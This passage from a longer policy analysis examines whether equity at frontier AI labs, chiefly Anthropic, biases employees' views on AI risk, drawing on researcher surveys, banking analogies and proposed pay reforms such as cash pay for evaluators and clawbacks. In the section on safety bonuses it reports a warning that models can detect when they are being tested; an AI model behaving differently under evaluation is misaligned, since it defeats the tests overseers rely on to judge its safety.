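The organisations that scrutinise the labs may depend for funding on the value of Anthropic's shares. Two of AI safety's largest donors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. Donations from employees would add to this dependence. There seems to be no public figure for how much of the field's income comes from Anthropic's shareholders.

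Political groups have to disclose more. Amodei and five of his employees supplied $3.15 million, or 64 per cent, of the $4.9 million that the lead Public First committee had raised by October. The committee can sincerely want regulation and still hesitate to support a measure that would ruin its funders. According to Citation Needed, critics already suspect that Anthropic is pushing policies that would help its business.

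A safety charity with a $10 million budget that gets half its income from people with Anthropic stock would lose $2.5 million if the share price halved and they cut their gifts in proportion. It would have to lay off staff, so it would have a reason to avoid campaigning for a halt to development even if no donor mentioned the subject. It could protect itself by selling donated shares at once, building up reserves and finding donors with no stake in any lab. But refusing the money altogether would leave less for independent testing and research, and few other donors have offered to replace it on a scale close to the founders' pledge.

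## Whether the labs change people's views or hire people who already hold them

Anthropic's employees have donated mostly to people who want to regulate AI, but they may have wanted regulation before they had any shares. Similarly, if a lab's staff seem too relaxed about danger, the lab may have changed their views or hired people who were already relaxed.

### Different causes, same survey result

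Suppose half of all AI researchers are worried about a catastrophe, and a lab offers jobs to 500 worried researchers and 500 unworried ones. If 20 per cent of the worried researchers and 40 per cent of the unworried ones accept, the lab hires 100 worried people and 200 unworried ones. Only a third of its hires are worried, even though the lab hasn't changed anyone's views.

Now suppose 30 per cent of both groups accept, so the lab hires 150 of each. Owning equity then leads 50 of the worried employees to believe there is little to fear. The lab again has 100 worried employees and 200 unworried ones, but this time the cause is an incentive effect. A single survey would find a third of employees worried in either case, even if everyone answered honestly.

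Worried people may also leave. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he called on other lab researchers to resign too. If half of the 150 worried employees left, 75 would remain on a staff of 225, which is again a third.

A lab known for caution may instead attract people who are worried about safety. Suppose it makes offers to 1,000 researchers, half of them worried, the same share as in the whole field. If 40 per cent of the worried researchers and 20 per cent of the others accept, the lab hires 200 worried people and 100 others. If equity then changes the minds of a quarter of the worried hires, 150 of the 300 staff are still worried. A survey would find no gap between the lab and the rest of the field, although equity had changed 50 people's minds.

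| What happens | Worried staff | Unworried staff | Share worried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worried accept half as often | 100 | 200 | a third |
| All accept equally, and equity changes the minds of a third of the worried | 100 | 200 | a third |
| All accept equally, and half of the worried resign | 75 | 150 | a third |
| The worried accept twice as often, and equity changes the minds of a quarter of them | 150 | 150 | a half |

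Working at a lab can also change people's minds for reasons unrelated to money. New employees work with colleagues who share certain assumptions, and they see models and test results that outsiders don't. What they learn could make them more or less worried.

Equity can also affect who joins a lab. A lab that offers very large stock grants will attract more people who want to get rich, and they may care less about safety from the start. Cutting their grants later would not make them more worried about safety, though offering smaller grants initially might have attracted different people.

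The cause also affects how much weight outsiders should give to lab employees' opinions. If employees formed their views before joining, their shares didn't produce those views, though they are still an unrepresentative group. If the shares changed their minds, their confidence is weaker evidence that the models are safe.

### Surveys of researchers in industry and universities

No one seems to have published a survey of a representative sample of frontier lab staff that covers both AI risk and their own equity. The closest substitutes compare researchers in industry with those in universities.

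The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly asked AI researchers for forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says about 20,000 people were invited, so roughly 14 per cent took part.

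An earlier version of the paper (2024) compares the two sectors. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. They differed slightly on how good the effects of human-level AI would be:

| Median probability of each overall outcome | Industry | Academia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
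| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were a little more hopeful about the benefits but no less worried about disaster. This counts against a large overall difference between the sectors, but it is weak evidence about the effect of equity, because "industry" covers every kind of company and few people in 2023 had equity stakes like those held at Anthropic today.

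Groups with equal medians can also differ in their other answers. On one version of the extinction question, the mean answer was 16.2 per cent and the median was 5 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. If equity had made that minority less alarmed, the median might not have changed.

People who decline a survey can also distort its results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and refused to take part because he thought they assumed that AI was an existential threat. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. If sceptics in industry and academia refused equally often, the comparison between the two sectors would be less distorted than the overall figures.

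Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to people attending a talk on AI risk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' figure. The two surveys differed in wording and date, but people who go to such a talk have presumably thought about the risk more than most and worry about it more.

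*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that reached more people and covered a wider range of issues. In June and July 2024, the researchers invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysed responses came from about 4 per cent of those invited. More than three-quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

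Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. We would expect this if working for a company made people complacent, or if complacent people preferred to work for one. But the sectors gave similar answers to most other questions, and some differences went the other way. Hype was the greatest worry for 7 per cent of researchers in firms, compared with 4 per cent of those in universities. Exaggerated claims can raise a company's share price, so an employee with equity has little financial reason to complain about them.

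Industry and academic researchers also had similar views on a rule that would cost AI companies money. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 43 per cent of industry researchers and 47 per cent of academics thought companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their work. The difference was not significant.

The same survey found that about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent favoured it (Tech Brew, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. The two questions differ, but opinion across the field may well have become more cautious. So if lab employees have grown more worried since 2024, they may only have followed the rest of the field. A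 study of equity would have to compare the change in their views with the change among researchers outside the labs.

Field (2025) asked more directly about catastrophe in a smaller survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, and the 111 who responded rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
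| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

Industry staff were slightly more dismissive of catastrophe than academics, yet they were the group least likely to call safety work a waste of time. They made up only 16 per cent of respondents, at most 18 people, so gaps of 0.2 to 0.4 points could easily be chance. The gap of about two points between safety researchers and industry staff is harder to attribute to chance. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in a fellowship on AI risk, which few people would join unless they already took the subject seriously. People's views may therefore be more closely tied to the kind of work they choose than to whether they work for a company.

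Recent surveys still reach few people at the labs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, nine of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Petitions reach many more. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports a final tally of more than 1,200 signatures on the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI research. But a petition records only the people who agree, so it can't show what share of their colleagues would have refused.

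*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting. If the 40 per cent refers only to those who had kept quiet, about a third of all respondents had done so at least partly because of equity.

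This is weak evidence about frontier labs, because "AI workers" could include people at almost any company that builds AI products, and their concerns could be about capability or accuracy as well as safety. The survey is also about whether workers voice their concerns rather than what they believe. Someone who stays quiet to protect her shares is still worried, and 72 per cent of respondents said they would support a pause.

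### What lab researchers say about the gap

Interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire misses. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and non-profits.

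The lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that could do AI research, while more of the academics expected major obstacles. Of the 25 people interviewed, 20 counted such automation among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants offered several explanations for the divide:

- "Deep believers" in rapid progress often leave academia for the labs, which is a selection effect.
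- Lab staff have watched the models improve at first hand and remember earlier objections that turned out to be wrong.
- Lab leaders encourage discussion of self-improving AI, whereas academics who raise it may look like cranks.
- Labs depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their models can do.

Only the last of these is financial, and it concerns companies rather than employees' own shares. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, as Moore and colleagues' experiment showed, so their explanations don't rule out an effect of equity.

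The divide also complicates the idea that equity makes people complacent. Believing that AI will soon be enormously powerful makes lab shares look more valuable and AI look more dangerous. An employee could therefore come to believe in rapid progress because it suits her finances, and end up more worried. Asking staff for their overall probability of catastrophe would mix their beliefs about how powerful AI will become with their beliefs about how dangerous it would be at a given level of ability. It would be better to describe a model with particular abilities and ask staff how likely it is to escape control.

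Academics are not a neutral comparison group either. One lab researcher thought that people in universities avoided the subject partly because they feared losing funding. If so, some of the gap between lab researchers and academics comes from pressure on the academics.

### Anthropic's interview question

Anthropic tries to select people who care about safety more than money. Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues nominated for the task. Axios' *Scoop* describes an applicant who was asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

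The question may not be standard. A former employee told Axios that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them. Some applicants remember a question about a stock crash, and others remember a more general one about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Two former employees said that the interview didn't originally include the question, though posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, show that candidates were getting it in 2025. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic had the culture interview itself from the first day.

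An unnamed source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer Anthropic employees are joining for the right reasons. His concern is reasonable because the company has grown so fast. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reported, but most of its present staff joined after a job there had become an obvious way to get rich.

Hiring alone could lower the share of staff who are worried about catastrophe. Suppose 80 per cent of the first 1,000 employees were worried, but only 40 per cent of the next 4,300. The worried share would fall from 80 to 48 per cent without anyone changing their mind. The early employees would also be the richest, so a survey would find that wealthier staff worried more. It would find this even if equity had changed the minds of a quarter of the worried early staff, because 60 per cent of the early group would still be worried,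 compared with 40 per cent of the later hires.

The interview question can't do much to prevent this, because the answer Anthropic wants is easy to guess and commits the candidate to nothing. Candidates discuss the question on Blind, and news outlets have published it. Fore reports that some candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, which a coach quoted in both articles called a good investment if it raises a salary by $200,000.

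An invented example shows how much rehearsal can weaken such a test. Suppose 30 per cent of candidates would sincerely accept the loss of their stock, and 90 per cent of those candidates pass the interview. If 30 per cent of the others also pass, 56 per cent of those who pass are sincere. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 80 per cent, the sincere share drops to 33 per cent, barely better than the 30 per cent expected from choosing candidates at random.

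The question may even work against honest people. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Few people would be happy to lose a fortune, so an interviewer who marks candidates down for saying so will favour those who really don't care about money, but also those willing to pretend.

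A candidate who answers sincerely may also change her mind later. She owns no Anthropic stock at the interview and can't know how she will feel once she has $10 million of it, so even perfect screening would remove only the selection effect.

### Bankers and economics students

People have also argued about whether jobs in other professions corrupt those who take them or attract people who are easily corrupted. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested 128 employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. They knew which side paid $20 on each toss, so they could make up to $200 by lying.

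Before the tosses, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group of the bankers about their work at the bank and the rest about everyday matters such as watching television. Bankers asked about everyday matters reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, about what chance would produce. Those asked about their work reported winning 58.2 per cent. People in other industries did not report more wins after questions about their own work.

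The bankers seemed honest unless something reminded them of the bank, so the bank hadn't simply hired people who cheat at every opportunity. But the experiment doesn't show that the job taught them to cheat, because they might have arrived believing that the rules are looser at work. The study also tested the effect of thinking about a job, not of owning shares.

The result is disputed. Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and in 2019 reported no significant increase in dishonesty. Most of the banks they approached refused to take part. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks with a more honest culture may have been more willing to take part, which would be a selection effect among employers. Norms may also differ between countries, or the original result may have been partly due to chance.

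The evidence of selection into finance is more direct. In *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry* (2023), Andrej Gill, Matthias Heinz, Heiner Schumacher and Matthias Sutter had business and economics students play a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to return. Years later, the researchers looked up the students' first jobs. Those who went into finance had returned less money as students than those who took other jobs, so the difference existed before they started working in finance.

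Economists have asked the same question about their own subject. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) reported that economics students were more likely than others to betray a partner in a game that rewarded betrayal. But people who choose economics may be more selfish to begin with. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) tested this at the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to give a few francs to two funds that help other students. They concluded that economists behaved differently because of who chose the subject, and that studying it did not make people more selfish.

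Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) found both effects at the University of Washington, using records of students' donations and courses over time. Economics majors donated less than other students, but taking economics courses didn't reduce their giving further. Economics courses did reduce giving among students with other majors. Perhaps the economics majors already held the views that the courses encouraged. If labs work the same way, equity might have the most influence on recruits who arrive without firm opinions about AI risk, and little on committed optimists.

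### Studies that could settle the question

Jha and Shayo avoided the whole problem by assigning shares at random. Labs are unlikely to do that, but other comparisons would come close.

One approach would be to record people's views before a lab hires them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. A larger panel of the same kind could start with doctoral students and follow them as some join labs. If future lab employees were less worried than their classmates before they applied, that would be selection. If their worry then fell faster than their classmates' did, something at the lab had probably changed their views.

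The panel would also have to keep surveying people after they leave the labs, or the departure of worried employees would look like a change of mind. It still couldn't separate the effect of equity from the effects of colleagues and inside knowledge, because employees encounter all three at once.

Vesting and lock-up dates could help to separate the effect of owning stock from the effects of colleagues and information. An employee who sells stock on a permitted date has the same colleagues and sees the same test results as the week before, but has less exposure to the share price. Anthropic's annual results in early 2027 will allow large sales. Anthropic could ask its staff the same questions anonymously a month before that date and a month after.

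News arriving with the results could change everyone's opinions, so the lab would need a comparison group, such as recent hires who can't sell because their stock hasn't vested. Suppose the share who are worried rises from 40 to 46 per cent among those who can sell and from 40 to 42 per cent among those who can't. The difference between the two increases, 4 percentage points, would be a rough estimate of the effect of being able to sell. If public criticism changed but the anonymous answers didn't, that would suggest the stock had been discouraging people from speaking rather than changing what they believed.

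Individual vesting dates are useful because they differ from person to person, as in Gong, Zhang and Zhou's study of quitting. But employees know these dates long in advance, and someone who has expected to own the stock since she was hired may have adjusted her opinions well before it vests. In that case, comparing opinions just before and after the date would miss the effect.

The most informative study might compare people who do the same work but have different amounts of equity. Suppose two engineers on the same team each received $1 million of Anthropic stock, one when the company was worth $58 billion and the other when it was worth $350 billion. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, the first would have about $26 million and the second about $4 million, ignoring new shares issued in between. They have similar colleagues and see the same evidence, so if the richer engineers were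 consistently less worried, equity would be a likely reason.

But early recruits may differ from later ones. The fairest comparison would be between people hired in the weeks just before and after a funding round raised the price at which Anthropic granted stock. The lab would have to check that the two groups had similar views when they applied.

All of these studies need large samples. A survey needs nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points when about half of people are worried. Two groups of that size would include about 60 per cent of Anthropic's staff. Surveying the same people repeatedly would reduce the number needed, as would a larger effect. But outsiders have no list of employees' equity holdings, so the labs would have to cooperate, and a lab that expected an embarrassing result could refuse, as most of the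 banks did.

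## Ways to design pay so that it does not reward haste or silence

Changing how a lab pays its staff could weaken their financial reasons to rush a release, oppose a regulation or keep quiet. But a change that helps with one of these can make another worse. For example, making staff wait longer for their pay may make them more careful about releases but cause them to lose more money if they leave in protest.

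### Cash for people who assess risk

The simplest proposal, from a discussion on an AI safety forum, is to give cash and no equity to the people who judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. An evaluator would then gain nothing if her lab released the model a month earlier.

Critics in the discussion replied that labs pay in equity because they are short of cash. One estimated that mid-level staff at the large labs earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 people would cost around $600 million a year. Defenders answered that a lab could sell shares to investors and pass on the money, and that few employees evaluate risk. At the same rates, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing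 and the accompanying private share sale, so a shortage of cash is no longer much of an obstacle there.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. One person builds the test, another interprets the result and an executive approves the release. If the lab pays only the first two in cash, the person with the final say may still have billions of dollars at stake. Paying evaluators in cash would also make it harder to move people between safety work and other teams.

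Recruiting would also be harder. A researcher who took $1 million in cash instead of stock just before a tenfold rise would have missed out on $9 million. The lab would have to pay a premium or accept that the job would mainly attract people who care little about money, which may be an advantage. Someone promoted from another team would keep her existing shares, and at Anthropic she can't yet sell most of them.

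Other professions already have such rules. American auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, but a ban on shares leaves other financial motives in place. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit-rating analysts gave more favourable ratings to companies that later hired them. An AI evaluator paid in cash might likewise hope for a job with equity on the team whose model she is judging.

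Moore and colleagues' experiment is another reason to expect only a modest improvement from cash pay, since agents on a fixed fee still leaned towards their own client. Cash pay would remove the influence of the shares, but the evaluator would still work for the lab.

### Pay that people can lose later

A lab could instead hold back part of an evaluator's pay for several years and cancel it if a model she approved caused an accident. Banks have done this since the 2008 financial crisis. European rules made them defer at least 40 per cent of senior bankers' bonuses, and at least 60 per cent of the largest ones. From 2015, British banks also had to keep the right to claw back a bonus for at least seven years after awarding it.

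In *The Squam Lake Report* (2010), 15 economists made the stricter proposal that important banks withhold a large share of each senior manager's pay for several years. Managers would lose this pay if the bank failed or needed a government rescue. The economists wanted the amount fixed in dollars, because deferred stock would still reward a manager whose gamble paid off.

Long deferral makes hiring harder. In October 2025, British regulators cut the wait for senior bankers' bonuses from as long as eight years to four, partly to help London compete. Very long deferral can also make managers less careful, according to *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022), which models how banks would rewrite contracts in response to deferral rules. In the model, moderate deferral makes managers more careful under some conditions.

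Employers can also offset a rule on one part of pay by changing another. When the European Union capped bankers' bonuses relative to their salaries in 2014, banks raised the salaries. A lab required to defer bonuses could similarly grant more ordinary stock.

Deferral can also encourage silence. An evaluator who would lose $2 million if an accident came to light has a strong reason to hide it. The lab could reduce this problem by letting anyone who promptly reports their own mistake keep the money. It could also keep the original payment schedule for employees who leave, so that deferral doesn't give them another financial reason to stay.

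Debt-like pay, such as a pension the company owes an executive, doesn't grow when the share price rises but may become worthless if the company fails. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) found that banks whose chief executives had more debt-like pay relative to equity before the 2008 financial crisis were less likely to fail and performed better. But this may be because cautious executives prefer pensions. Credit Suisse paid senior staff partly in awards that would lose their value if the bank got into serious trouble, and it still collapsed in 2023.

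At a frontier lab worth over $1 trillion, debt-like pay such as pensions would work much like cash, because the lab could lose 40 per cent of its value in an accident and still easily pay what it owed.

### One release under different contracts

Suppose an evaluator must recommend either releasing a model now or delaying it by three months for more tests, and the lab will follow her advice. The delay would reduce the lab's value by 3 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that the extra tests would find. Without the tests, the flaw would cause a serious but survivable accident and cut the lab's value by 40 per cent.

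Consider a researcher who has earned $2 million for past work, which her lab could pay in different forms. One is cash that the lab holds back for five years and then pays her unless a model she approved has caused an accident.

| Form of the $2 million | Gain from avoiding delay | Expected loss from an accident | Net gain from approving | Highest accident risk at which approving pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
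| Equity | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | 7.5% |
| Cash, already paid | $0 | $0 | $0 | No financial preference |
| Cash, held back | $0 | $100,000 | −$100,000 | 0% |
| Half equity, half held back | $30,000 | $70,000 | −$40,000 | 2.1% |

With equity, she gains only $20,000 by approving, because shareholders lose money in an accident too. But her shares don't reflect the harm to anyone outside the lab. Suppose the lab is worth $1.5 trillion, and the accident would cost it $600 billion and everyone else another $900 billion. The delay costs $45 billion, so it is worthwhile for society at any risk above 3 per cent, but she would profit from approving at any risk up to 7.5 per cent.

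If she is paid in cash, she has no financial reason to prefer either answer, though she may still want to please her manager. If the lab holds back the whole sum, she loses by approving a model that carries any risk, so she has a reason to keep asking for more tests. The mixed contract comes closest to the right threshold here, but only because the example specifies how large the damage to outsiders would be, which a real lab would have to guess.

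### Disasters after which nobody can collect

Deferral and clawback can't punish anyone for a catastrophe that kills everyone. The evaluator would lose the money anyway, so a clause cancelling it adds no further penalty.

Suppose the model also has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, which the extra tests would prevent. At the $50 million value of life used earlier, approving it gives her an expected loss of $500,000 under every contract. If she believes the 1 per cent figure, that loss far outweighs the $20,000 she would gain on her shares. But if owning the shares has persuaded her that the chance is one in 10,000, she will put her expected loss at only $5,000, which is less than she would gain. For this danger, removing a possible source of bias is more useful than threatening a penalty.

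The penalty can fail even in a disaster that doesn't kill everyone. If the disaster bankrupted the lab, the evaluator might lose her deferred pay whether or not she had approved the model, and nobody could take more from her than she owned.

Deferral is more useful for failures that the company survives. By 2017, the board of the American bank Wells Fargo had cancelled or reclaimed about $69 million in pay from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. A lab could do the same to a manager who hid bad test results, or who ignored warnings before thieves stole a model.

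A company could also cancel pay after a near miss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed something similar for companies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the worse disaster, which nobody could have sued over had it happened. In the same way, cancelling pay after a small accident could discourage people from risking a much larger one. It would also give people more reason to hide near misses, so someone outside the team would have to look for them.

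### Bonuses for safety

A lab could pay staff extra for meeting safety targets. Oil companies have long done this, and their record shows how misleading such targets can be.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were under control. The rate of injuries such as slips and falls is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

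The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig blew up on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, while executives were visiting to mark its seven years without a serious injury. Transocean, which owned the rig, still called 2010 its best year ever for safety, based on its injury statistics, and paid its executives safety bonuses. The executives gave the money to the victims' families after a public outcry.

Bonuses can also discourage people from reporting injuries. Pransky and colleagues (1999) surveyed workers at an industrial company that rewarded managers for low injury rates. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30 per cent had lost work time or needed lighter duties because of one. The study covered one company and can't show how much of the gap was due to the bonuses.

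Staff at AI labs could game safety bonuses, and outsiders could rarely check the results. A bonus for passing safety tests would reward staff for choosing easy tests, and Jacob Coxon warned that models can now detect when someone is testing them. Paying people for each hazard they find would encourage reporting, but staff could split one hazard into several. *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined social and environmental bonuses at the largest American companies and found that shareholders seldom had enough information to tell whether executives had earned them.

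Safety bonuses are also small beside equity. A $200,000 bonus matters little to someone who holds $10 million of stock, unless the lab gives her less stock.

### Capped returns

OpenAI tried to limit the reward for success. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and planned lower caps for later investors. It also capped employees' returns. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit parent.

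A cap on payouts discourages gambling only when people are close to it. Suppose an employee has a $10 million stake, and a risky launch is equally likely to double its value or wipe it out. On average the launch leaves her with $10 million, the same as playing safe. If her stake can never pay more than $12 million, the launch leaves her with $6 million on average, which gives her a financial reason to oppose it. A $1 billion cap would make no difference. OpenAI's caps were so high that they probably had little effect on anyone's daily decisions.

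OpenAI's caps on returns didn't last. In May 2025, Altman told staff that the caps had made sense when one company might dominate AI, but not with many strong competitors. OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation that October (Fortune, 2026), and investors and staff now hold ordinary stock with no limit on its value. Investors had made some of their money conditional on the change. If only one lab caps returns, it must compete for money and staff with rivals that don't, so a cap low enough to change behaviour would probably have to apply to the whole industry.

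### Shares in every lab

An employee who owned shares in all the labs would have less reason to care which one won. In the earlier example of three equal labs, someone with $10 million in one lab loses $2.5 million if it delays alone. Someone who splits the $10 million equally among the three loses nothing, because the rivals' combined chance of winning rises by as much as the slower lab's chance falls.

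She would still lose $2 million under a regulation that cut every lab's value by 20 per cent. Spreading her money among the labs therefore weakens her reason to race but not her reason to oppose regulation. Putting it in an index fund of the whole stock market would weaken both.

This design might make hiring cheaper, since a risk-averse employee should prefer $10 million spread across several companies to $10 million in one. The main difficulty is enforcement, because she could sell the shares in rival labs and buy more of her own lab's. A lab also can't easily buy stock in a private competitor such as OpenAI. Google's employees already have a very weak version of this arrangement, because Google owns part of Anthropic.

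Estimates from FDA committee votes were too uncertain to show whether ties to several companies bias people less than ties to one. Shared ownership can also weaken competition that benefits customers. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that it raised American airfares by 3 to 7 per cent, though other economists dispute the finding.

### Matched donations

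Anthropic reportedly gave three shares to charity for every one that early employees donated, up to half of their equity, and offered later recruits a smaller match.

Suppose an employee with $10 million of equity gives half to charity under the three-for-one match. A regulation that cut the lab's value by 20 per cent would now cost her $1 million instead of $2 million. But the charity would have received $20 million of stock, so it would lose $4 million if it hadn't sold any. She would have less of her own money at stake but a much larger unselfish reason to want a high share price.

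The lab could avoid this by paying the match in cash, or by matching only gifts to charities that sell the shares as soon as they can. Matching doesn't target silence directly, though an employee who has given away most of her wealth has less to lose by speaking out. Matching may also help with hiring, at least among people who already want to give.

### Protecting people who leave and criticise

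The 2024 dispute at OpenAI suggests a simpler reform to stop pay from rewarding silence. A lab could promise in its equity contracts, rather than in a press statement, that it will never cancel vested equity or force its sale because of what someone says. Former staff would join tender offers on the same terms as current staff and have years rather than months to exercise their options. The lab would give up little except its power over critics. One or two labs have already moved slightly in this direction by shortening the vesting cliff.

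A company could go further by letting a departing critic keep some unvested equity. If the engineer with 48,000 options could continue vesting for six months after leaving, she would keep another 6,000 options, worth $480,000 at the listing price, and forfeit $640,000 instead of $1.12 million.

An employee who expected to lose her job for poor work could invent a safety complaint to collect the money. The lab could ask an independent person to decide whether a complaint was sincere, without requiring it to be correct. Or it could give everyone who leaves the same six months, which would be harder to abuse but would help rivals hire the lab's staff. Jochem and colleagues' study of executives whose options vested early suggests that departures would rise noticeably, but it doesn't show how many of those leaving would have criticisms.

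### Rewards for whistleblowers

Governments can pay whistleblowers as well as protect them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers chosen at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 26 seemed to have moral motives, and eight had financial ones, though most of these had other motives too. Only four had used a legal process that could have paid them, so we can't tell from these cases how many more people would come forward for money.

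Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers studied suffered retaliation, and speaking up damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent. Everyone in the sample had succeeded in reporting wrongdoing, and most were well known, so the figures leave out people who gave up or never tried.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker suggest a higher percentage for AI workers unless the penalties are very large, because these workers may be giving up unusually lucrative careers. The reward must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation together and share the profit.

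Paying informants a percentage of small fines won't help much. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation and gives informants no share. Even 30 per cent of the maximum would be $300,000, about a quarter of the $1.12 million that the engineer with 48,000 options would forfeit by leaving. At that rate, it would take a penalty of $3.7 million to replace her loss, and $25 million to replace the loss of the researcher who would forfeit $7.5 million. Informants would also receive nothing for reporting a dangerous release that is legal, because there would be no penalty to share.

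Some people worry that money displaces moral motives. An engineer who would have spoken out from conscience might hesitate if colleagues could accuse her of doing it for the reward. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier that found conflicting experimental evidence on this, but also found that rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing overall. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020), a laboratory experiment, found that rewards substantially increased reporting and did little to displace people's concern for how others would judge them. But *The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010), a survey experiment, found that a reward could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt strongly that they should report something.

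Interviews with real whistleblowers suggest that financial and moral motives can coexist. In a study of 26 people who reported drug companies under a law that could pay them 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered, the main motives they gave were integrity, justice and altruism. People have obvious reasons to describe themselves this way, but Dyck and colleagues' finding that rewards bring more employees forward doesn't depend on self-reports.

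Rewards also attract useless tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. An AI whistleblower office would need enough technical staff to recognise the few that mattered. It would also have to discourage people from letting a violation grow to increase their reward, perhaps by paying less for late reports.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trustees

A company can leave employees' equity unchanged and instead give power to people who hold none. The most ambitious attempt at a frontier lab is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

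In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains how the company separated voting rights from financial stakes. The table also includes the employees' shares, taken from Anthropic's filing.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public, staff and founders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
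| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust, through one share | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few matters only | None |

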